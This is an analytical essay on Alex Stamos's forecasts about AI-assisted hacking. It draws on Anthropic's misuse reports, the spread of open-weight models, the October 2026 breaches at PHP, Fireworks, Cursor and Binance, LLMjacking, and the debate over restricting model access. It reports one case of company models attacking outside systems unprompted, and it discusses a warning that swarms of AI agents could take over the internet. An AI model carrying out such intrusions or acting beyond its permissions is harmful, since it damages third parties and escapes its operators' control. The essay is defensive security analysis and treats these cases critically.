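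But those logs may deter attackers less than he thinks. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that give a customer's software access to a model. Anthropic's records initially pointed to the keys' rightful owners, who also paid for the computing. Elite Russian spies used Claude despite the risk of detection, which suggests they preferred it to a private model for at least some tasks.

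The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" and are the most notable it has found. It doesn't say how many similar attacks failed. In two of its largest cases, the attackers got into a handful of about 30 targets in one and at least 14 of 42 in the other, but nobody knows how the same people would have done without AI. Anthropic adds that a human directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins, so more automation doesn't necessarily mean more damage.

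The day after the November 2025 report appeared, Jones (2025) argued in *Spotting cybercrime is working for Anthropic’s marketing* that an alarming story about Claude was good publicity, because the hackers' choice of Claude over homegrown models such as DeepSeek made Anthropic look ahead of its rivals. This is a fair point about motive, but a company trying only to impress would hardly have stressed that Claude invented results. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* also reported skepticism among security specialists.

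*Machine patience defeats human defenders* (2026) describes security professionals as still divided over the campaign in March 2026, when Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the US National Security Agency, discussed it at the RSA Conference. Joyce thought AI's false results limited such attacks for the time being, but he expected the attacks to become much more dangerous as AI improved.

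Anthropic quickly corrected one mistake. In its first summary, it wrote that Claude made thousands of requests per second. On November 14, it changed this to thousands of requests in total, "often multiple per second". That is still too fast for a person typing, but the original figure exaggerated the speed of the attack several hundredfold or more.

The November report also contained no indicators of compromise, such as internet addresses or file names, which other companies could use to search their own records for the same attackers. Anthropic included indicators for most of the hacking cases it described in September 2026. Outsiders can use these to check whether an attack took place, but only Anthropic has the logs that show how much of it Claude carried out.

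## How fast does he expect these abilities to spread, and have events agreed?

In April 2026 Stamos told KQED that the frontier models of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were six to twelve months ahead of open-weight models, many of them Chinese. His view of how fast hacking abilities will spread depends on this gap. Attackers who use a frontier model leave logs for the police, and the company can ban them. They avoid both risks by running an open-weight model on their own machines. So he expects the danger to rise most when open-weight models reach a level of hacking skill that frontier models already have.

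If he is right, defenders have six to twelve months after each new frontier model is announced to fix the flaws it can find. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026, so criminals would first be able to run an equally good model in private sometime between October 2026 and April 2027.

It seems to have happened a little sooner. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), the AI researcher Nathan Lambert names GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the open-weight model that reached Mythos Preview's level. Z.ai had released it by about early September, roughly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The true gap is somewhat longer, because Anthropic had the model before announcing it. Lambert says he isn't a security expert. American companies have also released better models since April, so open-weight models have caught up with a model that is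 no longer the best.

An attacker could still do serious damage with GLM-5.3. Lambert describes a test in which Epoch AI used it to build a website that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited in Firefox, even if they didn't click on anything. But an attacker would have to bring victims to the site and make use of the files.

### The forecasts so far

Stamos made most of his dated forecasts to Otto in March 2026, including that AI might write exploits as good as EternalBlue within a year. The US National Security Agency developed EternalBlue, which took over Windows computers across a network without anyone opening a file. It leaked in 2017, and attackers used it in two worldwide attacks, WannaCry and NotPetya. It stayed useful for years because so few people could make anything like it.

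| Forecast | Made | Due | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes working exploits on demand | March 2026 | September 2026 to March 2027 | True of the best frontier models since April |
| AI writes exploits of EternalBlue's quality | March 2026 | March 2027 | Not yet due |
| "Every 19-year-old in St. Petersburg" matches elite researchers | March 2026 | When Chinese open-weight models reach the American level of March 2026 (September 2026 to March 2027, by his estimate of the gap) | The models seem to have caught up; nobody has shown that the teenagers have |
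| At least two to three years of upheaval | March 2026 | March 2028 to March 2029 | Not yet due |
| Ransomware follows patches within a day | September 2026 | No date given | Open |

He was too cautious about exploits, since Anthropic announced Mythos Preview within two weeks of the interview. Attackers have been slower to show the same ability. By June, Google had confirmed one AI-developed zero-day, which the newsletter Resilient Cyber describes as a way around two-factor login. That is still far from every criminal being able to get exploits on demand.

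The forecast about St. Petersburg is the hardest to check, because nobody measures how well Russian teenagers can hack. If it had come true, investigators should by now be finding that many small, previously unknown groups have zero-days. Someone with access to a capable model may also still be unable to finish an attack.

Stamos's last forecast, quoted by Constantin, is that "Patch Tuesday will lead to Ransom Wednesday." Patch Tuesday is the day each month when Microsoft releases its patches. Stamos expects ransomware crews to use each patch to find the flaw it fixes and attack almost at once. The WannaCry ransomware struck in 2017, about two months after Microsoft had patched the flaw it used, so a company that installed patches once a month would have escaped. If the attack comes the day after the patch, the same company is exposed for up to a month every time.

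### Cheap attacks and expensive defense

In September 2026 Stamos wrote that the security problem of the next several years would be economic as well as technological. He contrasted attackers, who run open-weight models at almost no cost, with the schools and small banks that can't afford the best models. According to Constantin, Stamos added that defenders also have decades of old code to repair, and that only the richest companies and countries can pay for the models that find the most serious flaws.

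Attackers do have an advantage of scale. A crew that buys one exploit can use it on every organization that runs the program, while each of those organizations has to protect itself. Kevin Mandia told Otto that "one person on offense can create work for millions of defenders."

But defenders share costs too. A school district mostly runs other people's software, and when Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, it fixes it for every school. Having staff to install the patch promptly matters more to the district than AI prices, because it doesn't need a frontier model to search Windows for flaws. Stamos's argument applies better to a bank with its own old software, because no one else will check that code.

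"Almost no cost" also understates the attacker's expenses. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, says in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) that models from companies like Anthropic need machines that "are functionally supercomputers." Open-weight models may need less computing power, but one with similar abilities is unlikely to run well on a teenager's laptop. A ransomware crew with millions in income, however, can rent the computers.

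### October 2026

Security specialists call the wave of serious flaws and break-ins that autumn "Black October." It came soon after GLM-5.3, about when we would expect trouble if Stamos is right. The timing alone is weak evidence that AI was responsible, so AI's role in each case matters.

The most widespread emergency involved PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. In *The Hackening*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) describes how several researchers using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol identified two critical flaws, each rated 9.2 out of 10 for severity. An attacker could use PHP's weakness to take control of the computer running a website. The PHP Foundation planned to release patches on October 21, but the fix got out more than six hours early. Some sites, including the Internet Archive, went offline, and the message board 4chan stopped accepting posts.

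Dan Lorenc, who decided to ship fixed versions early, said his team had independently found the same problem by giving a frontier model the prompt "find bad vulnerabilities in PHP." This supports Stamos's claim that AI replaces skill in finding flaws, though the team had its own software for running such searches and already knew something was wrong with PHP.

Amazon reported attacks as early as October 17, four days before the planned release, so attackers already had an exploit, but this doesn't show how they got it. They could have found the flaw with AI, heard about it from someone preparing the fix, or known about it for years. The bug was 14 years old, and someone had noticed it in 2024 without considering it important. AI clearly helped find the flaws, but it is unclear what part it played in the attacks, if any.

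AI also helped the defense. Mowshowitz quotes Brewster Kahle, founder of the nonprofit Internet Archive, who said his staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP and simulated attacks with models running on their own machines. Stamos expects locally run models like these to be nearly free for criminals.

The attackers who broke into Fireworks and Cursor used less sophisticated methods. Fireworks rents out computing for AI models and has more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that a well-known criminal group stole account data and secrets, the digital keys that give people and programs access to a system. Fireworks discovered the theft on October 6. Later that month, attackers got into its development machines through another company's cloud service.

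According to 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, the thieves meant to steal access tokens for AI models and resell them through underground services, a crime called LLMjacking. Some companies have been billed more than $100,000 for a single day of this use. Like the stolen keys that the French-speaking activist used, this trade weakens Stamos's point about logs, because the logs initially identify the victim rather than the attacker. It also suggests that free open-weight models don't yet satisfy every criminal, since otherwise there would be less of a market for stolen access to other models.

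Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains that Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, had given Fireworks a key to a store of data for training models, and Fireworks exposed it. An attacker used the key to copy records of coding sessions, a few of which contained other people's passwords or keys. The attacker used these to get into Cursor's internal tools, and on October 29 planted a malicious copy of Anthropic's Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace. It stayed there for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

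Cursor's account doesn't mention the attacker using AI. Each step relied on finding a key where it shouldn't have been, which hackers have done for decades. AI mattered here mainly because it created new things to steal, such as access tokens and stored coding sessions full of secrets.

The theft from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, was the largest of its kind. Greig (2026), in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, traces it to June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software instead. Binance caught that attempt. In September the attackers offered another engineer a fake job, and during the second interview they told the engineer to download an assignment that contained hidden malicious code. They began spreading to two more devices on October 20 and had reached the systems that control Binance's wallets by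 October 29. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state group, but North Korea denied involvement.

Roberts (2026), in *Binance will survive the $6.3 billion hack*, finds no evidence that AI agents carried out the attack. He infers that the thieves at least used AI to improve their methods, because the attack was fast and they quickly moved the money through thousands of wallets. They may have, but an ordinary program can also move money to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Binance said that the attackers compromised its internal AI tools, but breaking into those tools doesn't show that AI planned the theft. TraderTraitor had also spent years robbing cryptocurrency companies with similar tricks, so its success is little evidence of whether beginners can now do the same.

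Other breaches in the wave provide more direct evidence of attackers using AI. When three more technology companies disclosed break-ins, Arghire (2026) reported in *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* that hackers had been stealing access tokens and using AI-assisted tools to speed up their attacks. This fits Stamos's claim about speed better than his claim about skill.

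### A "dark age"

Stamos discussed that October on Decoder, a podcast from The Verge. According to Le Fil IA's *L'IA a bouleversé la cybersécurité* (2026), a French summary written by AI, he said that attacks amplified by AI have largely overwhelmed the security industry, and that private groups and states such as Russia and North Korea now find and exploit flaws almost in one step. He expects a "dark age" while everyone adapts, but he isn't pessimistic about the long run. He compares the situation to the 1990s, when people were first connected all the time and hadn't yet worked out how to do it safely.

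The summary also says that the malicious extension went to about 5,000 companies, while Cursor reported at most 5,000 users. Cursor published its figure after the summary appeared, so Stamos may have had worse information during the emergency.

Jason Healey had made a similar historical comparison in July in *Driven by AI, the Future of Cybersecurity Will Resemble the Past* (Healey, 2026). He recalled January 2003, when a worm called SQL Slammer spread across the internet and the investment bank where he worked cut itself off for a week to install patches. He thinks AI may bring back a time when widespread flaws, rather than deception, cause most incidents. The PHP emergency looked just like that, and website operators even took their sites offline, as Healey's bank had. But the attackers of Fireworks, Cursor and Binance relied mostly on stolen keys and deception.

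Lambert says the number of known vulnerabilities is rising exponentially, and he expects it to take a long time to level off. This won't necessarily lead to more attacks, because attackers exploit only some vulnerabilities. But if that share holds steady, even at a low level, the number exploited will grow with the total.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that attackers exploit 1% of flaws. If that share holds while the yearly total of flaws rises from 50,000 to 100,000, the number exploited doubles from 500 to 1,000. If exploits still depended on a fixed number of experts, the share should fall, because the same people could exploit only as many flaws as before. A steady share would therefore suggest that AI was helping attackers too. But the count of exploited flaws wouldn't measure the number of victims, since one flaw may affect a single company or a million.

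Several experienced people think ordinary security measures can contain the threat. Johnson quotes Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of SentinelOne, Stamos's former employer, who complains that people use cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer" arguments. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at CISA, recommends that companies watch what AI agents do, limit their permissions and detect unusual behavior. Both were mainly answering fears of AI systems that attack on their own. This advice works less well against a criminal with an open-weight model, who has no reason to limit the model's permissions.

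Still, ordinary measures would probably have greatly limited what the attacker got from the first stolen key in October. Cursor took them after the break-in, when it restricted where its keys would work and began scanning more of its internal data for exposed secrets. Such measures do little to protect a website running a version of PHP with an unpatched flaw.

Ciaran Martin, who used to run Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, objects to warnings that lack a mechanism. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet. Martin called this "not a credible warning," because Amodei didn't explain how the agents would break in, stay in or escape the police. Stamos meets this standard better because he explains how attackers get the models and how patches lead to exploits, though he is vaguer about how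 many attacks will succeed.

Lambert also became less confident in October. A few weeks earlier he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos Preview as an open-weight model in April. GLM-5.3 had been out for over a month and little seemed to have changed. By October 30 he still largely held this view, but he was nervous and thought "fine" understated the disruption for people who weren't expecting any. He noted that the chaos had so far mostly affected those who run large digital products. He expects an expensive change in how the industry maintains software, and thinks people will muddle through.

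By late November ordinary people were worried too. The podcast Search Engine's interview with Stamos, *Should I take my money out of the bank?* (2026), takes its title from the question the show's makers had heard most often in months.

### Restricting the models

Stamos concludes that since nobody can stop the spread, defenders need access to the best models. He held this view in his 2023 testimony, and according to Constantin, the letter Stamos signed in June 2026 against the ban on Fable 5 made a similar case. The letter claimed that the ban hurt defenders more than hackers, which is plausible if hackers can switch to an open-weight model or steal access, while a hospital's security staff will obey the law. After a summer in which several companies' models attacked outside systems, Stamos went on Big Technology to discuss the limits of pausing AI development and on Plain English to discuss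 what governments could do.

Companies also can't simply remove a model's ability to attack software. Schneier argues that a model that can review code and repair its vulnerabilities necessarily has the knowledge to exploit them.

The case for restricting access starts from the same gap that Stamos describes. If criminals will have an equally good model in five or six months, defenders can use those months to repair software first, so restrictions may be worthwhile even if they only delay the spread. Anthropic tried this when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected companies and open-source projects. In its announcement, which Lambert quotes, the company warned that the consequences "could be severe" once such abilities spread. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so a government can't undo a mistaken decision to permit one.

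Stamos accepts some delays. He told KQED that the industry was in a race to fix vulnerabilities before adversaries could exploit them. He presented Anthropic's limited release as part of that effort. His objection applies more strongly to a ban that also shuts out defenders, or one that lasts after criminals have caught up.

The PHP emergency supports both sides. Lorenc's team found the problem with a five-word prompt. A criminal with the same model and tools might have found it too, which is a reason to let maintainers search first. But the Internet Archive needed Claude that same night because its old versions of PHP required their own fixes. If only a few large companies had been allowed to use such a model, the Archive would have had to write those fixes by hand or wait for someone else to.
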